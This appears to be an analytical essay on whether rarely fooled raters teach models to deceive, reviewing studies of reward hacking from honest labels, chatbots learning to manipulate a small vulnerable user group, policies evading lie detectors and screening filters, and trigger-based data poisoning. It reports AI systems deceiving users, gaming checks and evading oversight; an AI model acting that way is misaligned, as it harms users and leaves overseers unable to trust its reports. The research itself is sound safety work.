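Real reward models rarely give 15 outputs the same score, which makes the effect weaker. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, a misleading output that scores 0.5 above the average gets an advantage of 1. The extreme case is more likely with a rater or an automatic check that only passes or fails an output. The calculation supports the shard theorists on tasks where honest work usually succeeds, but much less on tasks where only a convincing falsehood gets any reward.

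### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If the credit-assignment reply is right that training strengthens the process behind an output, it could strengthen a bad process even when the output is good and the rater makes no mistake. Pessimists may find this possibility more worrying than their own argument. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested it with programming problems.

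Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem might ask for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, with a test that expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case, which Azarbal and colleagues counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini an instruction to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and collected its reasoning and programs. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
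2. They kept only honest solutions. They had the model make ten attempts at each problem, selected attempts that weren't hacks, and used a language model and their own inspection to remove any that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on these examples with the instruction removed, so that it learned to produce the same reasoning and programs in response to the problem alone.

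The last step, removing the instruction, is called re-contextualisation. Every program in the training data was honest, but the trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Training the model on its honest solutions with the instruction left in made it hack less often.

The model's reasoning explains at least part of this. The model mentioned the test cases in 50% of the training examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and identified one of the tests as incorrect in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it noticed the bad test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct program. Most examples were less suspicious than this one. When a reader asked for a random selection, Azarbal and colleagues judged 2 of 10 to be suspicious, 1 borderline and 7 innocent.

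The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through patterns in its outputs that seem unrelated to it. If that were the whole explanation, the effect should have disappeared when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples, but it persisted. Every model hacked more after re-contextualised training than after training with the instruction left in. Re-contextualised training made GPT-4o hack more than it had before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less.

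One commenter had a plausible explanation for the mixed results. A model may have weaker habits about how to reason than about what kind of answer to give, so training on these examples directly changes its reasoning more than its answers. Its answers then follow its reasoning. A model that already hacks most of the time has little more to learn about considering hacks, so it mainly learns from the honest endings.

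Azarbal and colleagues report that re-contextualised training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A commenter called this comparison misleading, with some justification. The ordinary training kept the instruction that encouraged hacking, so it may have taught the model to hack when told to, rather than in general.

The experiment is good evidence that correct labels don't guarantee a good result, but it differs from RLHF in several ways. The researchers used supervised training on selected examples and tested one kind of coding task, along with a multiple-choice version of it. A model can also pass a faulty test without misleading anyone. Reinforcement learning doesn't usually involve generating outputs under one instruction and training on them under another, and Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's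 leading models hack.

The comparison that kept the instruction in place is more reassuring than the headline result. The model learned from honest solutions it had produced under pressure to hack, including any suspicious reasoning in them, and it still hacked less afterwards. So rewarding some suspicious reasoning isn't enough to increase hacking. It also seems to matter whether that reasoning is more suspicious than what the model would normally produce in that situation.

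#### Whether the result vindicates shard theory

Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces previous computations. In a retrospective published with *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, he said this idea had let him predict and encourage the research's success. He also said that before 2022, most people thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve that selects policies with high reward, and few suggested that a policy's reasons for acting would determine how it generalised. He added that his prediction was less precise than a bet that suspicious reasoning would lead to suspicious behaviour.

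The commenter Oliver Daniels objected to the claim of novelty. Before 2022, researchers had already widely discussed models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, and in their accounts of deceptive models, training typically strengthens deceptive thinking after the model has stumbled on it. In his view, shard theory's contribution was to emphasise that the order of events in training matters and that models may learn a collection of rough habits instead of a single goal. He thought broad claims about novelty distracted from the interesting scientific question of how much the order matters.

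Other commenters agreed with Turner, at least in part. One pointed out that the older accounts concern a model that earns reward in pursuit of the wrong goal, whereas this model learned a reflex that did nothing to earn reward. Another thought that many people would have predicted the result from a description of the experiment, but that most of the credit should go to whoever thought of running it. The commenters also disagreed about how unusual the setting was. In earlier experiments where good labels led to bad behaviour, the test situations differed from the training situations. Azarbal and colleagues drew their test problems from the same set as their training problems, but one reply under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* argued that the two still differed, because they had removed all the hacks from the training data but not from the test.

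The most useful objection separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Training on a successful answer strengthens the line of reasoning written out before it.
- Training on a successful answer strengthens the internal computation that caused it.

The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning. That reasoning is part of the output, so training directly makes its words more likely. The experiment doesn't settle the claim about internal computation, which is closer to what Turner originally wrote. As the commenter explained, the gradient follows the easiest way of making the same words more likely, which may be a different computation from the one that produced them. Turner corrected his essay because of this problem.

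Several readers suggested removing the reasoning and training the model on the programs alone. If the increase in hacking then disappeared, the reasoning must have caused it. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this experiment would be very informative. They also predicted that halving the number of examples whose reasoning mentioned the tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

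The result makes part of the dispute over premise 5 easier to study in models that reason in writing before they answer. Suppose a rater sees only the final report, which is false, and approves it. The reward also reinforces the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, whether that was a thought that the rater wouldn't check or something more ordinary. Researchers could collect the misleading outputs that raters approved and count how many followed a written plan to mislead. A high count would weaken Turner's reply, but a low count wouldn't settle the matter, since written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

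### Whether a learned trick spreads

A more direct way to test premise 5 is to train a model on one kind of misbehaviour and look for others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes such an experiment, using invented scenarios in which a model could exploit a flawed measure of success. After the model was trained on examples of hacking that did only minor harm, its rate of successful hacking in scenarios involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In another version, the training examples involved no oversight, yet the rate rose from 23% to 50% in scenarios where the model had to evade oversight to succeed.

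Evading oversight is close to deception, and the training examples hadn't shown the model how to do it. This supports the pessimists' view that a model trained on one kind of exploit can learn something broader. However, the scenarios all had a similar structure, so the model may have learned to recognise the format. People who checked the scenarios found that 88% of the ones with an opportunity to hack worked as intended. The model also learned from examples chosen because they contained hacks, which is very different from occasionally being rewarded for a hack among thousands of honest successes.

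EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that how readily hacking generalises depends on the model. The non-profit research group built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. When the researchers instead fine-tuned these models on some types of exploit, the models got significantly better at unseen types only if the prompt asked them to hack. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised a tendency to hack much more readily.

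These exploits target automatic tests, so they show how cheating spreads, not how lying to people does. But the difference between the two model families is hard to reconcile with a simple form of either theory. The Qwen models didn't acquire a general disposition to cheat, as they should have if rewarding an exploit always built one. The GPT-OSS models improved at exploits they had never practised, which shouldn't have happened if the reward strengthened only the particular trick.

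## How large a share of fooled judgments is needed

Shard theorists expect a policy that is rarely rewarded for deception to develop little tendency to deceive. But how rare those rewards are depends on which judgments we count. Raters may be fooled in only 2% of all cases but in most cases of one kind, and a policy that can recognise that kind can behave differently in those cases.

Suppose 200 out of 10,000 raters can be fooled, and a cue in the prompt, such as how raters describe themselves, helps identify those 200. The cue is present for 180 of them (90%) and for 98 of the other 9,800 (1%).

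| Whom the policy tries to mislead | Number of raters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2% |
| Only raters with the cue | 278 | 65% |
| Only raters without the cue | 9,722 | 0.2% |

On the hard task from the break-even calculation, where honest work earns 0.1 and a failed attempt to mislead loses 1 point, misleading pays off when it succeeds more than 55% of the time. Misleading every rater would earn −0.96 on average, but misleading only the raters with the cue would earn 0.29 from each of them. The best policy therefore misleads the 3% of raters with the cue and is honest with the rest, much like the selective rule in Cotra's example of the altered records.

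The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds of success with the cue = overall odds × (share of foolable raters with the cue / share of other raters with it)

In the example, the ratio is 90, which turns odds of 1 to 49 into about 1.8 to 1. We can also use the rule in reverse to find how many raters must be foolable before misleading raters with the cue increases the expected reward on this task.

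| Cue present for | Smallest share of foolable raters |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no cue) | 55% |
| 90% of foolable raters, 10% of others | 12% |
| 90% of foolable raters, 1% of others | 1.3% |
| 90% of foolable raters, 0.1% of others | 0.14% |

The share of fooled judgments needed varies from case to case. The policy doesn't have to identify most of the foolable raters. A cue that picks out only 9% of them and 0.1% of everyone else has the same ratio of 90.

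Averaged over all 10,000 raters, the selective policy earns only about 0.005 points more than an honest one. A policy that had to treat all raters alike would do much better by being honest, which earns 0.1 points, than by misleading everyone, which loses 0.96. But if the policy can treat raters who show the cue differently from the rest, its incentive to mislead them is the 0.19 points it gains on each one.

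### An experiment with 2% vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to pick out vulnerable users. They trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings.

| Setting | The user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful habit and wants support for it | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
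| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking worked, or raise doubts about the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Language models played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The chatbot being trained was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely.

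In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot on the top sixteenth by rating as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. They used a variant of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs of answers to the same prompt. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

When every user could be won over by harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. It had rarely given such replies before training, except in some of the advice scenarios, and it found them only by random sampling. The same happened with three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

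The researchers then made most of the therapy-talk users resistant. Each user had a short profile, which the chatbot could read as its memory of earlier conversations. The vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the resistant users' profiles implied that they made their own decisions. Only the vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits.

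Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of other users. Williams and colleagues also tested one of these trained chatbots on two user profiles that differed only in character traits, and it gave a harmful reply to one and a suitable reply to the other.

The training method may have given the small share of conversations with vulnerable users more influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as good examples for the model to learn from. If each round ranked all the conversations together, the 2% with vulnerable users could have supplied up to 32% of those examples.

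#### How good the cue had to be

A profile that calls someone gullible is a strong hint that they can be fooled. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and resistant users, Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles called vulnerable users gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. A cue can therefore be unrelated to why a rater can be fooled.

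In another version, the two groups began their conversations identically, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later replies. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with resistant users. If these rates held when only 2% of users were vulnerable, about 93% of the users it treated harmfully would be resistant and would mark it down. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the proportion of vulnerable users. When fewer users are vulnerable, harmful behavior toward a user the chatbot cannot yet identify earns less reward on average.

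#### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could mislead a developer who relied on them. The tests were already poor at finding the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training, as expected if it misbehaved only with users the tests didn't include.

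The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Screening often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the screening model to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot sometimes learned clearly harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the screening.

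Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with 10% vulnerable users, then had it write out its reasoning. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Some of its reasoning showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit, and in rare cases the reasoning was openly harmful. This is some evidence of strategic deception, although the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its replies.

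#### What simulated users can't tell us

A language model told to act as a gullible user probably rewards harmful encouragement more consistently than any real person would. Its profile also makes its vulnerability almost explicit, whereas real users give weaker and less reliable signs. The booking tool failed every time, so the chatbot had no honest way to please those users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They decided against a trial with real users because of the cost and ethical problems.

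The 2% result is also about encouraging harmful habits, which isn't the same as making users believe something false. The false booking reports are closer to deception, but the researchers didn't test those with a vulnerable minority. No user in that setting could see that the booking had failed.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. But the model does see the task, so it could learn to mislead on the kinds of task where most raters are easily fooled. With those reservations, the result is good evidence that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit a small, recognisable group, but weak evidence about how often this would happen in practice.

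### Errors that follow no pattern

Mistakes that no cue predicts do much less harm. Most of the evidence comes from training with automatic checks, where researchers can corrupt the reward deliberately and see what happens. In Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, the quantity that decides the outcome is

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that earn approval, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that do. For GRPO with two kinds of answer, they derive the following equation for the probability p of a wrong answer:

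dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The equation has the same form as the one for the two-option policy in the previous section, with J as the reward advantage of correct answers. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and errors in the reward only slow this down. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. If J is exactly zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers.

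By this rule, a rater who approves 70% of wrong answers may do little lasting damage if they also approve 95% of correct ones, because J is then 0.25 and training still favors correct answers. A rater who approves only 60% of wrong answers but 55% of correct ones makes training favor wrong answers. In experiments on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, Rad and colleagues found that accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

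Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. Average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training at every error rate they tested up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that the true losses could be larger and that these figures don't establish a general limit.

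Models differ in how much reward error they tolerate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. They also report that approving wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones, even when J is the same. The sign of J is therefore a useful guide, but it doesn't guarantee recovery in a real training run.

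#### Applying the threshold to people

We can estimate J for the people in Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment. When half the answers are correct, as was roughly the case with the general reward model, J equals 1 minus twice the overall error rate. The error rate rose from 40.8% before training to 48.2% afterwards, so J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. These raters took no part in the training, and the experiment had serious flaws, but the calculation shows how a policy that becomes more convincing can bring its raters close to the threshold.

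J can also be high overall but negative in some cases. Suppose raters usually approve 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. In 5% of cases, where the correct answer is unwelcome, they approve 60% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. If correct answers are equally common in both groups, the overall J is about 0.70. But J is −0.35 in the 5% of cases where the correct answer is unwelcome, and a policy that can recognise those cases would learn to give wrong answers there.

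The theory also assumes that the policy sometimes produces a correct answer. If it never does, even a perfectly accurate rater can only compare wrong answers with one another and with admissions of failure.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two models on long decimal sums, which are easy to check exactly, and made the check accept any answer that contained a chosen word.

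When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers with it. Their arithmetic improved for a while and then plateaued, since they now earned full reward whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", the model began to write computer code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for this model, compared with 64.3% with "Certainly" and 85.6% under an accurate check.

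The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. "Certainly" tended to come before normal working, while "python" came with code that the model couldn't run. Egashira and colleagues measured this with "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing a trigger score on an accurate check. They then tested many triggers made of three word fragments. Triggers that were common at the start usually made performance collapse if they came with bad answers and level off if they came with good ones.

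Rare triggers that went with bad answers became rarer and did no harm. This supports the shard theorists, because the accurate part of the reward suppressed a habit that the errors would have reinforced. However, the researchers had chosen triggers that appeared in 5% to 15% of the original model's answers, so even the rare ones were far more common than a lie that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. Gupta and Joshi also report that the models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Shard theorists would expect such an inconsistent reward to have little effect, but this result comes from a single trigger in an arithmetic task.

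Two further results show that the overall error rate can be a poor predictor of how training goes. In one, the check accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept near misses on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers but training went worse, apparently because the models learned to aim too high or too low. In the other, the check rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, so an initial error rate of nearly 100% on correct answers only delayed its improvement.

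The researchers also used an accurate check for some training steps. One accurate step in every ten restored most of the lost progress when performance had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required one in every two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, because they had learned to combine it with correct working and the accurate check did not penalize it. Similarly, if a rater's approval depends on a confident tone, occasional audits for accuracy may correct the answers but leave the tone unchanged.

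### Predictable errors that did little harm

A pattern in the errors isn't enough to make them dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring mistakes in a widely used set of programming tests. The tests always accept certain wrong programs, and these mistakes are concentrated in particular problems. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original tests and another with much larger sets of tests, using the same 250 problems and 400 training steps for both.

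The weaker tests inflated the model's apparent success by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the model trained with them did only 0.20 points worse than the one trained with the larger tests. It was rewarded for mistakes about as often in the first training steps as later, and two other small models gave broadly similar results. Zhang inspected 2,821 of the wrongly rewarded programs and found real faults in about 48%. The rest failed the larger tests for reasons that didn't make them clearly wrong.

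This is probably because the policy had no single trick to learn. In the largest group of wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem won't usually pass the tests for another, whereas the word "Certainly" worked on every sum. Zhang's untrained models also made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without making them more common.

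This counts in the shard theorists' favour, because the errors were consistent and the policy could have learned to repeat them on each problem. But the models were small and the training short, and Zhang doesn't claim the result would hold for larger models or longer runs. The faulty programs were also honest attempts, as far as anyone could tell. A false claim to have tested a program is easier to reuse, because the same sentence can follow any program.

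Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. In one case, a language model acting as the judge approved answers that merely began as if they were about to reason. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the heading "Thought Process:". No human rater would approve that, so the case shows how completely training can exploit a reliable weakness, but not how easily people can be fooled. Gupta and Joshi also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

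### Small shares of corrupted data

Security researchers study how much training data an attacker would have to corrupt to change a model's behaviour. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, planted examples that rewarded harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They report that corrupting as little as 0.5% of the preference data could be enough for direct preference optimisation, compared with at least 4% in earlier attacks on training with PPO. Such small shares can be enough because the corrupted judgments all involve a trigger that the model can recognise. Ordinary raters' mistakes are not planned this way, so they form a clear pattern only by accident.

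Models can also be trained on examples of cheating before reinforcement learning starts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first learned from another model's worked answers, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those answers, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance only stopped improving. The early examples seem to have made the outcome worse, though with so few models we can't tell whether they made cheating more likely.

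When a policy can't tell raters apart, a small group's influence depends on how strongly its members can express approval. Ghasemi and Crowley consider a learner that follows the evaluators' average score. Suppose an honest answer is truly 0.1 points better than a misleading one. If 2% of evaluators overrate the misleading answer by 10 points, they raise its average by 0.2 and put it ahead. If they can overrate it by only 1 point, they raise its average by 0.02 and the honest answer stays ahead. A thumbs-up button that counts every vote equally therefore gives some protection against a small group, as long as the policy can't recognise its members.

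The effect of a small bias also depends on how much data there is. Under the bounds that Shi and colleagues prove, bias starts to matter more than ordinary sampling error when its total reaches roughly √(T/n), for T rounds and n raters. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds and one rater, bias reaches this threshold when the rater's choice probabilities are wrong by an average of 1 percentage point. With 100 raters, an average of 0.1 points is enough, because their random errors largely cancel out.

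### Training with a lie detector

A detector that catches most lies reduces the share of lies that earn a reward, but the policy might learn to tell the ones it misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this by adding a lie detector to the step that assigns preference labels to a model's responses. They used a dataset of about 65,000 examples with paired truthful and deceptive responses, then checked whether the trained policies had become honest or had learned to evade the detector.

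How deceptive the policy became depended on the detector's accuracy, how far training let the policy move from its starting point, and how much the policy explored. With GRPO, which trains a policy on responses it generates itself, some policies learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive responses more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest policies if the detector caught a high enough share of lies or if the penalty for moving away from the starting point was strong enough. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on responses collected in advance, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

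A detector that catches 80% of lies may still miss one kind nearly every time, so its average accuracy can't explain this pattern by itself. A policy that explores freely is more likely to find that kind of lie, which may be why GRPO could produce evasive policies when direct preference optimisation usually didn't.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, training that penalised detected lies sometimes produced policies whose lies escaped detection, which supports the pessimists on one important point. The experiment also shows that this outcome isn't inevitable, even with an imperfect detector. Their dataset made deceptive responses readily available, so the results are less informative about a policy that seldom lies to begin with.

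### When rarity protects honesty

The rarity of fooled judgments supports the shard theorists' argument most when raters' mistakes are scattered at random among tasks that the policy can do honestly. Misleading outputs are then rewarded occasionally, but honest work of the same kind earns more on average, and the policy has no cue for when to mislead. Rarity also helps their argument when each mistake rewards a different false output, as in Zhang's programming problems, because rewarding one does little to make the policy produce the others.

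The rarity of raters' mistakes protects much less against deception when the mistakes share a cue and the same trick works in all of them. If raters are fooled in 0.1% of a million judgments, training contains 1,000 rewards for deception. If those rewards were scattered across unrelated tasks and tricks, they would compete with far more rewards for honesty. But if all 1,000 went to the same false claim in one kind of report, the policy could learn to make that claim whenever it wrote such a report and be honest everywhere else.

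When the policy can't do a task and admitting failure earns nothing, even scattered mistakes by raters can favour misleading outputs. Rewarding admissions of failure would help, even if raters were fooled just as often.

To know whether they are protected, developers therefore need error rates for particular kinds of case as well as an average. In the example with 10,000 raters, suppose the policy has learned to mislead only those with the cue. A random audit of 500 judgments would include about 14 from these raters, who would be fooled in nine of them. The overall rate of fooled judgments would be 1.8%, and those nine would look like ordinary mistakes unless someone grouped the results by the right cue.

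## Whether occasionally rewarded deception persists

Developers who discover that raters have been rewarding a deception will usually correct the reward and continue training. If occasional rewards build only a weak habit, as shard theorists expect, the deception should then disappear easily. But psychologists have known since the 1930s that animals and people often keep up a behaviour longer after rewards stop if it was rewarded only some of the time. They call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where extinction means the decline of a learned behaviour that no longer earns rewards.

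### The effect in people and animals

The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported the effect in 1939. He taught people to blink at a signal by following it with a puff of air to the eye. Once the puffs stopped, people who had received them on a random half of the trials kept blinking at the signal for longer than people who had received them on every trial. The result seemed paradoxical because fewer pairings of signal and puff should have produced a weaker association.

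*Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* describes a later experiment in which children learned a rule about a sequence of responses. One group received a reward for every correct response, and the other for only some correct responses. The rewards then stopped for both groups.

| | Always rewarded | Sometimes rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses during training | 74.9% | 65.7% |
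| Correct responses after rewards stopped | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| Fall | 23.5 points | 7.0 points |

Shard theorists could cite the first row, where inconsistent rewards produced a weaker habit while they lasted. Pessimists could cite the second, where that weaker habit persisted better after the rewards stopped. Children varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

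*Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, describes the effect as ubiquitous and found in many species. The evidence is less clear for the kind of conditioning Humphreys used, in which a signal predicts an event regardless of what the learner does. *Chapter 6*, from a University of Louisiana textbook on learning, calls those results contradictory, while *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* counts the effect among the best-known findings in the field. A deceptive model is rewarded for what it does, so the experiments on rewarded actions are the closer comparison.

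### Why animals persist

Mowrer and Jones proposed that an animal used to missing rewards takes longer to notice that they have stopped. A single failure shows that something has changed if every attempt used to earn food, but if only a quarter of attempts did, ten failures in a row would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. *Chapter 6* describes a test by Dyal and Sytsma, who gave two groups of animals one session of constant rewards and one of partial rewards, in opposite orders. The group that had partial rewards last persisted longer once rewards stopped. Both groups had missed equally many rewards, so the difference must have come from the order, as Mowrer and Jones would expect.

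According to Abram Amsel's theory, an animal that expects food and doesn't get it becomes frustrated. Rats in one of his experiments ran faster after a missed reward. When only some attempts are rewarded, a frustrated animal often gets food on its next attempt, so it comes to associate frustration with food. When the rewards stop altogether, frustration keeps it trying. An animal that has always received food has never learned to carry on while frustrated.

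E. J. Capaldi explained persistence by memory instead of frustration. In his account, an animal that gets food while remembering an unrewarded attempt learns that such a memory predicts food. With Waters, he gave one group of rats five rewarded runs down an alley, a second group ten, and a third group five unrewarded runs followed by five rewarded ones. The third group persisted longest after the food stopped. These rats had no reason to expect food on their first five runs, so it is hard to see how frustration could explain the result.

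Robert Rescorla found evidence against both theories in 1999. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, explain that he trained the same pigeons with both kinds of cue in mixed trials. If frustration or the memory of a missed reward caused the persistence, the birds should have responded to both cues equally after rewards stopped. Instead, they kept responding longer to the partially rewarded cue, and several experiments with rats have since found the same.

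Seitz and colleagues suspected that the important experience was responding without reward. Their pigeons could peck a key for food when a coloured rectangle appeared on a screen. Pecking always earned food with two of the colours, and on about a quarter of the trials with the other two. For one of the partially rewarded colours, the key was missing on the unrewarded trials, so the birds saw the colour without getting food but never pecked without getting food. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories predict extra persistence with both partially rewarded colours, but the birds showed it only with the one where they had pecked without getting food.

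The proposed explanation is that unrewarded pecks build an inhibitory association, separate from the one that makes the bird peck. Each unrewarded peck moves the strength I of this association a fixed fraction α of the way towards its maximum of 1:

new I = I + α(1 − I)

If I is 0 when the food stops, the first unrewarded peck adds α. If training has already raised I to 0.6, that peck adds only 0.4α, and pecking declines more slowly. The model needs more work, because in it enough partial training would eventually stop the bird from pecking altogether. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that real animals don't stop.

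### When more reward means more persistence

The effect depends partly on how researchers measure persistence. Suppose one behaviour falls from 100 responses a minute to 50 and another from 60 to 40. The first is still more frequent, but the second has kept a larger share of its original rate. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, prefer the relative measure. They compare a behaviour's rate to the velocity of a moving body, and compare its resistance to disruption with the body's mass, so the rate alone doesn't show how well the behaviour resists disruption.

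By this measure, more frequent rewards usually make a behaviour harder to disrupt when one animal experiences two schedules in alternation. In one of Nevin's experiments, food arrived at unpredictable intervals, 60 times an hour in the presence of one signal and either 300 or 10 times an hour in the presence of another. Across experiments of this kind, the data roughly fit

m₁ / m₂ = (r₁ / r₂)^0.35

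where m is resistance to change and r is the rate of reward. With 300 and 60 rewards an hour, the ratio is about 1.8. A disruption that halves the better-rewarded behaviour would therefore cut the other to about 30% of its original rate.

Rats have shown a similar reversal when they could choose between two bars, one that had always delivered food and one that had sometimes delivered it. Once neither bar delivered food, they pressed the always-rewarded one more. The usual effect still appeared between groups of rats that had trained on a single schedule. Nevin (2012), in *Resistance to extinction and behavioral momentum*, reconciles such findings by treating the end of constant reward as a large disruption in itself, so a constantly rewarded behaviour may be stronger but is also disrupted more when the reward stops.

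*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes another way to measure persistence, by counting missed rewards instead of responses. Suppose one animal used to earn food on every attempt and another on a quarter of its attempts. Once the food stops, the first gives up after 20 attempts and the second after 60. The second animal made three times as many attempts, but it missed only about 15 expected rewards, compared with 20 for the first.

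This matters for deception because a language model is trained on many tasks in the same run, and raters fall for some deceptions more often than others. That is more like one animal on several reward schedules than separate groups of animals on one schedule each. So even if models learned exactly as animals do, the deceptions that seldom worked wouldn't necessarily last longest.

### Whether the effect carries over to trained models

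Every explanation of the animal effect relies on something besides the current strength of the behaviour, such as an expectation, a memory or a second association. The two-option policy used earlier to calculate learning speed has only one parameter, z, which determines how often it misleads the rater. Two copies with the same z therefore respond to the same later training in the same way, whatever reward schedule produced that z.

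When the two copies have trained for equally long, the one rewarded more consistently for misleading the rater takes longer to unlearn it, which is the opposite of the animal effect. Suppose both begin by misleading the rater half the time. Misleading earns the first copy 1 point more than honest work on every attempt, but earns the second copy this extra point on only half of its attempts. After 20 units of training, the first misleads the rater 94% of the time and the second 87%. If honest work then earns 0.5 points more than misleading, the first copy takes 40 units to get back to 50%, and the second takes 20.

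Policy-gradient training also differs from animal learning when rewards stop. If honest and misleading outputs receive the same reward, neither scores above the baseline on average, so the expected update is zero. The policy then keeps misleading the rater at the same rate, apart from random drift. A penalty for moving away from the base policy would pull that rate back towards its original level. But if developers use the already deceptive policy as the reference for the next round of training, the same penalty helps preserve the deception.

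Real training is more complicated. Many optimisers keep running averages of recent updates, although these fade quickly. A network also has many parameters, so two models that mislead equally often may do so for different reasons and respond differently to correction. These complications could make the reward schedule matter, but they give no general reason to expect deception to persist longer when it is rewarded occasionally than when it is rewarded every time.

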